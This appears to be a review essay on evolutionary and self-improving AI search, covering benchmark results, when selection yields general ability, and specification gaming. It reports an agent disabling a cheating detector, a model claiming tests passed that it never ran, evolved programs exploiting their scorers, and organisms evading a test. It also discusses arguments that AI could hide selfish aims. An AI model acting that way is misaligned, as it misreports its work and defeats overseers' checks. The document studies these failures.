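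*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) lets an agent redesign the search while it runs. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues argue that agents with shared notes can all concentrate on the current best program, and that reminders don't necessarily correct the habit that causes this. Their agent begins with an ordinary evolutionary search. It decides how many candidates to try before it next reviews the results, and can then change how it chooses parents, tests programs, keeps records or instructs its helpers. For example, if one family of programs has stopped improving, the agent might write a tool to track the gains in each family, then use it to shift effort to others. It can undo a change that didn't work without losing the programs it has found. It can't change the official score or the total number of attempts.

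Ahmed and colleagues tested Organon on 21 tasks. It had the best result on each of ten problems from programming contests, and its average was 20.5% above that of EvoX, a method that evolves some parts of its own search strategy. It came first in three of four tasks on code for graphics processors, with speed-ups of up to 1.67 times over the strongest competitor. These scores measure the programs Organon found and don't isolate its skill at revising itself, which the transfer experiment with hyperagents tried to measure separately.

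### How much of the gain comes from selection?

Selection helps most when a good solution needs several improvements that rarely appear together. Suppose it needs three, and each appears independently in one of every hundred programs a model writes. All three will appear together in only one program in a million. A search that detects each improvement and builds on it needs about a hundred attempts for each, or 300 in all. But this works only if the score rises after the first improvement. A better model that produced all three together once in every fifty attempts would make an elaborate search unnecessary.

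Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, make a related argument for recombination. Even when sampled many times, a model mostly produces the kinds of answers to which it assigns high probability. Combining parts of different answers can produce one that the model would almost never write by itself. Their analysis shows that such answers are unusual but doesn't show that they are correct. To pick out the useful ones, their method breaks the problem into smaller goals and scores each answer by how many it meets.

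*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports the best test of how much selection contributes in practice. It compares ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 of language-model use per problem. ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same kind, stands in for AlphaEvolve, which is not public. Repeated sampling asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model some earlier programs, but picks them at random from those that ran without errors, so a program's score doesn't affect whether it becomes a parent.

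Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These are the results for the five problems on which a higher number is better:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown) | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
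| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

The simpler methods were also faster, because they can run more programs at the same time. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

How people stated the problem mattered more than which search method they used. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

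This evidence is limited because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and that system used cheaper models for some of its work. The twenty-dollar budget was also small, and selection may matter more in a long search, after the easy improvements have been found. AlphaEvolve's much better kissing number might be an example of this, but its budget and instructions were different, so the cause is unclear.

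Selection can even do harm when the test is noisy. In a second experiment, Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design harnesses for competition mathematics. The winning designs lost more than 10% of their accuracy on new problems, because designs could win by luck on tests of about a hundred examples. A simple human-written harness did best. It asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

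The search around a model can still make a large difference. With the same model on the processor task, OpenEvolve needed about two and a half times as many cycles as CORAL. But CORAL's advantage came largely from letting the model test its own work, take notes and decide what to try next, which is a better use of the model's judgment more than a better form of selection. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports an open system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, using models whose weights anyone can download. Results of this kind evidently don't require a leading company's own models.

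### The limit set by a frozen model

In almost all of these systems, the language model's weights never change. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its tools and instructions for two weeks, but the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit what their system can achieve. A better harness can give a model the right information, catch its mistakes and let it try again, but it can't help much if the model never produces a good idea or can't recognize one.

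An agent can raise the limit somewhat by storing what it learns outside the weights. CORAL's notes let later attempts start from lessons that the model didn't have at first, but the same frozen model has to write and understand the notes. Moving an evolved harness to a newer model can raise the limit at once, as the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed, but that improvement comes from people training another model.

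Selection can also produce data for training a model's weights. Xu and colleagues used their evolutionary search to find correct answers to hard problems, then trained models on those answers. On one set of multi-step reasoning questions, ordinary training with GRPO lowered a small model's accuracy from 4.0% to 2.1%, because the model found too few correct answers to learn from. Training on the search's answers gave consistent gains on such tasks. AlphaEvolve affected the weights less directly, by speeding up Gemini's training by 1%.

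A fully self-improving system would rewrite its own training program and use it to train a new model. Zhang and colleagues leave that for future work because of the computation it would take. Their search could test 80 agents in two weeks because each new agent required only code edits. If each candidate were a newly trained language model, the same search would need 80 training runs to find out which changes helped.

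## When does selection produce general rather than narrow ability?

Selection tends to produce general ability only when narrow tricks stop working. That can happen when the tasks are too varied to memorize, when they change faster than inborn habits can evolve, or when every test uses new tasks. Experiments that meet some of these conditions have produced agents that can handle unfamiliar tasks, but only within a limited range, such as one simulated world or one kind of computer work. Language models have much broader abilities, which they gained mainly by learning to predict text.

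### Why narrow tricks usually win

A population gets better at whatever raises its score, and a narrow trick is often the shortest way to do that. Suppose each candidate is a program that steers a robot through a maze with 20 junctions, turning left or right at each. A list of the 20 correct turns takes 20 bits. A rule that works in many mazes, such as keeping to the left-hand wall, might take 400 bits. Choosing the best of 1,024 candidates supplies at most 10 bits per round, so the list could evolve in as few as two rounds, while the rule would need at least 40. The list is also easier to evolve in small steps, because getting the first ten turns right takes the robot halfway, while half of a wall-following program may not move it at all.

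With a thousand mazes, the lists take 20,000 bits and at least 2,000 rounds, while the rule still takes 400 bits, so the population will probably evolve the rule if a path of small improvements leads to it. But the rule helps only in mazes, and the test does not select for any wider ability.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem about searches that never test the same candidate twice. Averaged over every possible fitness function on a finite set of candidates, all such searches perform equally well, which seems to rule out general ability.

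Suppose there are three candidates and each either passes or fails, so there are eight possible fitness functions. Whichever candidate a search tests first passes in four of the eight cases. After testing a second candidate, the search has found at least one pass in six cases, even if it used the first result to choose which one to test. Using the first result this way doesn't help on average, because it gives no information about whether the other candidates pass.

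The theorem depends on giving every fitness function equal weight, and almost all of those functions have no pattern. If each candidate is a string of 20 bits, there are about a million candidates and 2^1,048,576 ways to mark each one pass or fail. Programs shorter than a million bits can compute fewer than one in 2^48,000 of these functions. The problems that people and animals face are far more regular. For example, objects that fell yesterday will fall tomorrow, and similar gaits usually carry a robot similar distances.

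The theorem implies that an ability can be general only across tasks that share some structure. A population can acquire such an ability only if its own tasks have that structure or if people build the structure into the search. The theorem doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible or that all search methods are equally good in practice.

### Why natural selection seldom favours intelligence

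Natural environments have plenty of structure, yet most animals have small brains and do well with inborn habits. One reason is that intelligence has the drawbacks Shulman and Bostrom list, which are greatest for animals that die young.

Lifespan can strongly affect whether learning is better than an inborn habit. Suppose an animal that learns where to find food finds none for the first ten days, then one meal a day. An animal with an inborn habit finds a meal every day from birth if its surroundings match those of its ancestors, and otherwise finds nothing. Over 100 days, the learner gets 90 meals, so learning is better if the chance of a match is below 90%. Over 12 days, the learner gets only two meals, so learning is better only if that chance is below about 17%.

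The costs also slow later progress, because any improvement that depends on an earlier mutation has to wait for that mutation to spread. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the standard formulas. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. If the cost of a larger brain reduces the advantage to 1%, the chance falls to 2% and the time rises to about 2,600 generations.

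Engineers don't have to accept these trade-offs, because they can choose what to reward. Shulman and Bostrom add that an engineer's search, unlike natural selection, could exploit how similar mutations often have similar effects.

### What makes broad ability pay

Researchers have proposed several conditions under which a population should become more general. The most basic is variety in the tasks, which the maze example illustrates. Each trick covers one task, so with enough different tasks, a shared method takes fewer resources than a separate trick for each.

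Another condition is that tasks change within a candidate's lifetime. If the surroundings change only over many generations, selection can keep inborn habits up to date. If they change faster, each candidate has to learn for itself. But learning is useless if the surroundings change again before the candidate can use what it learned, so change favors general ability only over a middle range of speeds.

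Scoring candidates on unseen tasks removes the reward for memorizing, because stored answers to last round's questions don't help with new ones. New tasks also expose candidates that scored well by luck, like the mathematics harnesses that Gideoni and colleagues tested.

The tasks also have to stay at the right difficulty. If every candidate fails, or every candidate succeeds, the selected parents are no better than the rest and the breeder's equation gives no improvement. Competition can adjust the difficulty automatically, because each candidate's opponents improve along with it.

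The last two conditions concern how new candidates arise. One is a diverse population, which keeps skills that selection doesn't currently favor but that might later combine with others. The other is variation that can put old parts to new uses. One edit can add the wall-following routine to a robot that climbs stairs if the routine is a separate piece of a program, but if it is spread across thousands of weights that also control balance, adding it may make the robot fall over.

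### Opponents and obstacle courses

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (2019) tested how competition shapes ability, but it did not test selection as a method, because the agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of gradient training. Two teams, each with one to three simulated agents, played in an area with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Neither team earned points for using the boxes or ramps.

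Each success by the hiders or the seekers gave the other side a harder problem. For about the first 25 million games, the agents only chased and ran. The hiders then learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push ramps against the walls and climb in, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps away first. After about 380 million games, the seekers discovered that they could ride on top of a box, which the researchers had not known the simulation allowed.

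The OpenAI team then tried the agents on five other tasks, including counting objects and building a shelter. With further training, agents that had played hide-and-seek did better than both comparison groups on three of the five. Competition had produced a long series of inventions, but only part of what the agents learned helped elsewhere. The team suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily.

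POET, which researchers at Uber introduced the same year, evolved the tasks along with the agents. Each member of its population was an obstacle course paired with a two-legged walker that was learning to cross it by an evolution strategy. POET made new courses by altering old ones, such as by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers, and it preferred courses unlike those it already had. It periodically tested walkers on one another's courses and replaced a course's walker when another did better.

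Moving walkers between courses helped them improve. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into a crouching gait. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. Once back on the flat course, the upright walker learned to do better than the crouching one had. The walkers eventually crossed courses that an evolution strategy could not master from scratch. But POET produced a collection of specialists, each fitted to its own course. This result is better evidence that varied tasks help a search avoid dead ends than that they make any single agent general.

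### Millions of games

DeepMind's XLand project (2021) trained each agent to handle a wide range of tasks. These were games in a simulated three-dimensional world, with goals such as holding a particular object or keeping it out of an opponent's sight. Agents in the fifth and last generation trained on 3.4 million distinct tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The agents learned mainly through gradient training. Selection played a supporting role through population-based training, which tuned the settings that determined which tasks each agent practised and favoured agents that did reasonably well across the range over agents that excelled at a few games.

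The final agents scored at least some reward on almost every test task that a person could do, including games they had never played in training. When they had no ready solution, they often tried things until something worked. The argument about variety predicts this, because no agent could store solutions to millions of games, but moving objects around and detecting when the goal is met helps in nearly all of them.

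AdA, DeepMind's 2023 successor, added learning within a lifetime. The agent played each new game several times and kept its memory between attempts. Some games had hidden rules, such as two objects that turned into a third when they touched, so the agent could do well only by experimenting and remembering what happened. Although its weights were fixed during the test, it adapted to new games within minutes, about as fast as human players. It adapted better when its training tasks were more varied, and when the training procedure chose tasks near the limit of its current ability.

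XLand and AdA are the best experimental support for the first four conditions, although neither relied on selection alone. Every test game used the same physics and much the same kinds of goal as the training games, and neither project showed that its agents could do anything outside the simulated world.

### Separating selection from the test

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) tested how well an evolved harness works on tasks that were not used to select it. The search changed only the harness, not the language model. A different team built the Darwin Gödel Machine.

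DarwinX tries to prevent an improvement on one task from damaging performance on others. It compares each new harness with its parent on every task and accepts it only if the total change is positive and the losses stay below a limit. Suppose a parent solves task A in all three attempts and task B in none, while its child solves each task in two of three attempts. The child gains two thirds on B and loses one third on A, for a net gain of one third, but it still fails if the limit on losses is less than one third. A child that passes must repeat its successes in a further test before it can become a parent. DarwinX also keeps harnesses that do worse overall, because they may solve a task that no other can, and it tries to merge harnesses with different strengths.

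Zhang and colleagues ran four tests, each of which put more distance between the tasks used for selection and the tasks used for the final score:

| Final test | Tasks used for selection | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) | The same tasks | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld (41 command-line tasks) | 94 other tasks from the same set | 61.0% | 68.3% |
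| WebArena-Infinity (1,260 tasks on web applications) | 300 invented tasks on the same applications | 43.5% | 93.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | not reported | 84.2% |

On TerminalWorld, the score on the tasks used for selection rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the score on new tasks rose by only 7.3 points, from 25 solved to 28. Most of the apparent progress did not carry over to new tasks, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the selection score came from a changing subset of tasks. If the starting and selected harnesses were equally good, a difference of at least three tasks would arise by chance about 45% of the time. With a second model, GPT-5.5, the number solved rose from 20 to 23, but the starting harness had three failures caused by faulty infrastructure, which may account for much of that gain.

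The WebArena-Infinity result looks far stronger, since the score more than doubled on tasks that played no part in selection, and a different program judged success in the final test. But the starting harness came from a coding agent and was unusually bad at using a browser. A standard browser harness with the same model scored 86.1%, so about 43 of the 49.5 points gained brought it level with a tool people had already made, and about seven went beyond it. The invented tasks also involved the same ten applications as the final ones, so the test measured transfer to new tasks on familiar software.

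SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark tested other than the one used for selection. The evolved harness scored 3.4 points more than another strong harness, but Zhang and colleagues don't report their starting harness's score. The result therefore shows that the agent was good at software repair after evolving on Terminal-Bench, but not that evolution made it better at it. Repeated runs of a single agent on SWE-bench Verified can also differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points, according to earlier work they cite.

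The comparison on Terminal-Bench itself is not entirely even, because the evolved harness ran with the model's reasoning effort set to high, while the starting harness ran at the default setting. Zhang and colleagues argue that effort alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since a third harness scored only 78.0% at a still higher setting. They also found that the evolved agent spent most of its extra effort on the six tasks it newly solved, where it took about twice as many turns.

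The evolved skills are easier to call general. On Terminal-Bench, the search added seven skills, all for checking work and none containing knowledge about a particular subject. The agent first writes down what an acceptable result must look like, then runs its program, compares the output with that description, and fixes any faults. A separate search with a different judge produced similar procedures in the harness for web applications.

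Zhang and colleagues are partly right to conclude that general competence evolved rather than patches for particular benchmarks. Checking one's output is useful in almost any computer task, but especially in benchmarks, which all mark a finished result as right or wrong. It would help less with a task that has no clear standard of success, such as choosing a research question.

DarwinX provides less evidence about whether diversity matters. On TerminalWorld, four specialists solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the new tasks, and a merged harness solved 28, one more than the best of them. In the web experiment, the search rejected every merger it tried, and all the gains came from a single line of descent. The tests that removed the archives from the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents are better evidence for keeping a varied population. Both systems also carried some of their gains over to new tasks.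 Each of these systems started with a language model that could already do many things, and selection made the agents use that breadth more reliably.

### What evolution selected chimpanzees for

Humans are the only known case in which selection produced very broad ability, and it did so late. A few million years after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, people had language, science and spacecraft. Some writers infer that AI might also pass suddenly from narrow to general ability. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano disputed this inference with what is now called the changing-selection-pressures argument.

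Christiano argues that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that made humans powerful. A chimpanzee's success at feeding, mating and fighting depends very little on designing tools or passing on knowledge. Fairly simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both, but would have brought them few extra offspring. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to matter, evolution could improve them quickly.

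Christiano argues that human ability rose suddenly because evolution began selecting for different traits. AI developers always aim for useful systems, so he expects usefulness to grow more steadily. An ability that nobody is measuring can still jump, as culture did in our ancestors.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* offers three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture, with rough probabilities that each is the most important. Culture may be of little use to them given their other abilities (40%). It may be useful but selection did not favour it (45%). Or it may be too complex for them to acquire (15%). Only the second gives much support to Christiano's view.

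The first explanation could produce a sudden rise even under steady selection for culture. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time. The skill passes down a chain of about ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, the average is 20, and at 99% it is 100. Small improvements in memory or attention would make culture far more valuable once copying was good. Ngo also doubts that the gap between individual and group benefit was much of a barrier. Chimpanzees behave altruistically towards one another, and language could have begun among relatives, as other forms of cooperation probably did.

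Ngo also objects that people may overlook simple improvements, as evolution did. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after a critical book, *Perceptrons*, appeared in 1969. Developers also understand little of what happens inside the networks they train, and may end up rewarding whatever is easy to measure in the hope that it carries over to other tasks. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* similarly notes that researchers have mostly optimized narrow substitutes for intelligence. Ngo gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make some animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Christiano's argument needs both, so it would have a 15% chance of being right if the two were independent. Ngo stresses that the numbers are very rough and says that the exercise changed his view only a little.

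Yudkowsky uses the same history as evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind. About 3.2 million years separate the early hominid *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each cognitive improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the later stage should have taken far longer than the earlier one. Other apes should also have had time to partly catch up, for example by developing a simple language. He grants that selection on brains probably became more intense, which weakens the inference from these dates. But he argues that mutations with steadily shrinking benefits would rarely have spread.

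His account of anatomy is more relevant to generality. A complex organ evolves step by step, because a gene that is useful only in combination with another gives no advantage until the other is common. A few hundred thousand generations were too few to build a new kind of brain, and the human brain does look like an enlarged chimpanzee brain in its gross anatomy. If so, most of the machinery for general thought already existed in apes that used it for other things. This fits the condition that variation must be able to reuse old parts.

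Natural selection gave humans broad but uneven abilities. Our ancestors were not selected for playing chess, yet the world champion Garry Kasparov could compete with a computer that examined far more moves per second. Yudkowsky infers that Kasparov could use brain areas that evolved for sight and planning to play chess. People cannot do the same for multiplying long numbers, and a pocket calculator outperforms them at it.

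Culture may also explain much of the apparent jump in human ability. Pope emphasizes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what an animal learns dies with it, and that people avoided this loss by teaching one another. AI developers can already save what a system has learned and build on it, so they don't face a comparable loss.

One case can't settle the dispute over speed, but on both readings the breadth of human ability is a by-product of selection for something else. A developer who wants to select for breadth directly needs a score that measures it, and most current benchmarks are the narrow substitutes that Christiano's critics describe.

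### Breadth from predicting text

Language models became general without any selection among agents. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. It was never scored during training on translation, question answering or arithmetic as separate tasks, but it could do all of them to some extent after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Ngo cites it as a case where developers optimized something easy to measure and hoped the skills would generalize.

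This is a clear counterexample to the idea that general ability requires competition, a population or a struggle to survive, but much less of one to the other conditions. Text is extremely varied, and predicting it well takes some grasp of grammar, geography, program code and people's motives. Much of it appears only once or a few times in training, so a model is constantly scored on passages it hasn't seen, and it can memorize only some of the passages it has. Each document also has its own subject and style, which rewards a model for picking up patterns as it reads. Breadth of ability therefore seems to depend more on the range of tasks than on whether a system learns by selection or by gradient descent.

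People wrote the text that language models learn from, and it records the results of thousands of years of culture. A model can learn concepts and methods from it that a population in a simulated world would have to discover for itself. The success of language models therefore doesn't show that general ability is easy to produce from nothing, whether by gradient descent or by selection.

Pretraining on human text gives selection a much better starting point. A search that begins with a language model can look for habits that make existing knowledge more reliable, as DarwinX did, and each edit can draw on all the text the model was trained on. But the supply of human text is limited, and Ngo expected language models to run short of data relatively soon. Developers who need more variety than people have written down would have to get it from tasks and environments, where narrow tricks like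 those that solve a single maze would again be the easiest way to score.

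## What else does selection produce besides the ability it rewards?

Selection favours anything that raises a candidate's score, including ways of scoring well without doing the task. A robot with a trick that works in only one maze still does the task, because it reaches the exit. Other candidates exploit a gap between what the fitness function measures and what its designers wanted, so their scores rise while the intended ability doesn't. Some researchers fear that competition could also give AI systems selfish traits that nobody chose. Whether it does depends largely on who decides which systems get copied.

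### Falling instead of walking

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. One comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. The creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, some with a somersault. Falling turns a tall body's stored energy into speed without balance or coordination, so it is much easier to evolve than a gait. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

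In another experiment, researchers wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their lives. Each network encountered a series of objects and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so no network could inherit knowledge of which ones to eat. High-scoring networks evolved, but they had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to eat every other object.

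This experiment met one of the conditions that should favour general ability, since the answers changed faster than inborn habits could evolve. It still produced a trick, because the order of the objects followed the same pattern in every generation. The networks scored like good learners, and the researchers discovered the trick by examining the networks themselves. Lehman and colleagues think gaps between the intended goal and the measured one are probably the most common source of surprise in the field.

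The problem extends beyond evolutionary algorithms. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe 26 cases from across machine learning in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection. They argue that building on large pretrained models has not solved the problem and can make it worse.

### When a language model writes the changes

Because a language model makes its changes for a purpose, its exploits can be more elaborate than those random mutation produces. One AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that the system had created a new type of list and changed what the list's length meant. An AI critic helped users by looking for known loopholes before a search began, but new ones still commonly appeared during the search.

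In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs had to choose which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited memory. Two evolved programs kept everything, and the evaluator never checked whether they stayed within the memory limit. The researchers added the check, corrected both programs and tested them again. They also discarded a later result whose score came from a change to code the search was not supposed to alter.

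In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents that rewrite their own harnesses, one agent disabled a check. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already had a fault that selection had not caused. When its prompt grew very long, it sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of running the command. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none.

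Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't imitate tool calls. Their system added special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own prose showed that it was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations and using real tools. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating, after its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had stopped recording the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, which disabled the detector without fixing the underlying problem.

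The agents could not see the code that checked for invented results. Zhang and colleagues report that cheating was more frequent when they could.

### How one exploit takes over

Suppose one of the engineer's hundred walking robots has an exploit that outscores every legitimate gait, and it passes the exploit to its five offspring. The second round has five robots with the exploit, and the third has 25. The twenty highest scorers in the third round then all have the exploit, so every robot in the fourth round inherits it.

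In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits in 600 searches that applied three evolutionary methods to five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The top-scoring program scored about five times as high as the best from repeated sampling, but it had scheduled only three transactions. In the worst search, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit.

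Programs of this kind won only three of the 120 searches on that task, but anyone who runs many searches and keeps the best result is likely to end up with one. If each search has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, the chance that at least one of forty will do so is about 64%. The other tasks varied in how easy they were to exploit:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Searches won by such a program | Evolution's best score relative to sampling, before and after correction |
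|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | 5.06, then 1.02 |
| Planning data broadcasts | Understated costs | 2 of 113 | 1.08, then 1.05 |
| Planning data broadcasts | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Almost unchanged |
| Serving a language model | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | Unaffected, because a filter removed them |
| Circle packing and Heilbronn triangles | No exploits found | 0 of 120 each | Unaffected |

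The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks check the output directly, for example by confirming that every point lies inside the triangle. The understated broadcast costs were harder to catch because running the programs again gave the same false figures, and only a comparison with the real network exposed them.

Oved and colleagues also gave evolution and sampling the same number of tokens, because each evolutionary proposal used about six times as many as an independent sample. After both corrections, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on Heilbronn triangles. This supports the earlier finding that simple methods often match evolutionary search, but the result depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% on the three non-mathematical tasks, and no winning program used the transaction exploit.

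*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes another defence. A separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the test and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. This should slow the spread of exploits, but the agent becomes part of the fitness function, so selection will favour any exploit the agent fails to recognize.

### What a rising score measures

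A rising score can reflect growing ability, exploitation of the evaluator, or both. Scoring candidates on unseen tasks reveals memorized answers, but not an exploit that works on every task the same evaluator marks.

This matters most for systems that improve themselves. An agent that disables a detector raises its score without getting better at coding, which is the skill the Darwin Gödel Machine needs to design better successors. So scores could keep rising after real improvement had stopped.

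Some exploits take more ability than others. Falling over takes no intelligence, but redefining the length of a list takes some grasp of how the evaluator works. More capable language models will probably find exploits that weaker ones miss, so a test that is adequate for one generation of AI may not be for the next.

### Could competition make AI selfish?

None of these programs needed a motive to exploit its test. In 2023, however, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection will also shape what AI systems pursue. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. Natural selection occurs wherever all three hold, in programs as well as animals. Hendrycks expects them to hold for AI, because developers will build many different systems, copy the successful ones and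 drop the rest.

Selection often favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. An AI agent that breaks the law when it is unlikely to get caught has more options than one that never does, so the company that owns it may prosper and other companies may copy the agent. Animals help their relatives and others who can return the favour, but an AI far more capable than people would not be related to us and would have little to gain from our help.

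The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and it has often produced obedient animals with little aggression, because people kill dogs that attack humans or prevent those dogs from breeding. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. What evolves then depends on what the breeders want. The result need not be safe, since an army could select AI systems for lethality, as people have bred fighting dogs.

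Hendrycks argues that competition limits developers' choices, because a company that insists on safe systems may lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition, helped by regulation and, in aviation, by customers' demand for safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has more uses and more ways to go wrong, and that its developers understand it less well. Breeders also had limited understanding, yet they shaped animals and crops long before anyone understood genes, though some experiments went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous.

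Breeders can reject only the traits they notice. An AI that was already somewhat selfish, and understood how people were selecting AIs, might hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Selection could produce such an AI only if each generation became slightly more selfish without developers responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

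One of Lehman and colleagues' cases suggests that concealment, at least, can evolve without a motive. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested every mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady at first but later rose. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test by its inputs, which were always the same, and to stop copying during it.

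Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance and copied quickly afterwards. He succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. His earlier tests had removed only the organisms that revealed their speed. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply only partly, because the organisms controlled their own copying and domesticated systems do not.

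### Which conditions present systems meet

Both sides agree that it would be dangerous for AI systems to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and expect it to produce the traits Hendrycks fears. The two sides disagree about whether selection under human control, in a competitive market, would produce those traits too.

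Current evolutionary systems meet all three of Lewontin's conditions but do not control their own reproduction. People write the fitness function, start and stop each run, and decide whether to use the result. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure chooses the parents, and the agents cannot edit it. An agent would also gain nothing by protecting itself, because the archive keeps every working agent. Organon's agent can change how its search chooses parents, but those parents are the programs it is working on, not copies of itself.

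However, people have looser control over these systems than over dog breeding. A breeder who lives with dogs will notice one that bites, but nobody looks at most of the candidates in an evolutionary run. People use foresight when they write the test, but selection during the run depends only on what the test measures. So far this has produced faulty programs and a disabled detector. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, but the same tests would not stop a selfish trait from spreading if it raised scores.

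Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems in charge of their own development would probably plan their successors deliberately, so blind selection would not return. That would remove Hendrycks's reason for expecting selfishness, but there is another. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it survives and acquires resources, so it might seek both without having evolved to do so. Boudry and Friederich leave that argument aside.

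Chalmers finds the values of evolved AI especially worrying, because systems that evolved by maximizing their own reproduction would be unlikely to defer to another species. He thinks people could keep some control by using artificial selection to decide which systems reproduce. But a fitness function can reward only the behaviour it measures, so a system could score well by behaving acceptably during the test, as Ofria's organisms did. Chalmers adds that even if people approved of the first systems' values, more intelligent successors might not keep those values.

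## How does the speed argument reach a fast takeoff?

The speed argument reaches a fast takeoff through feedback in which machines improve the computers they run on, and the intervals between improvements can shrink so quickly that they add up to only a few years. In the simplest versions, growth becomes infinite at a definite date, and nearly all of it happens in the last few months before that date. These versions rest on strong assumptions, and the people who proposed them did not take the infinity literally. But a fast takeoff requires only a small part of the predicted growth.

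### Solomonoff's equations

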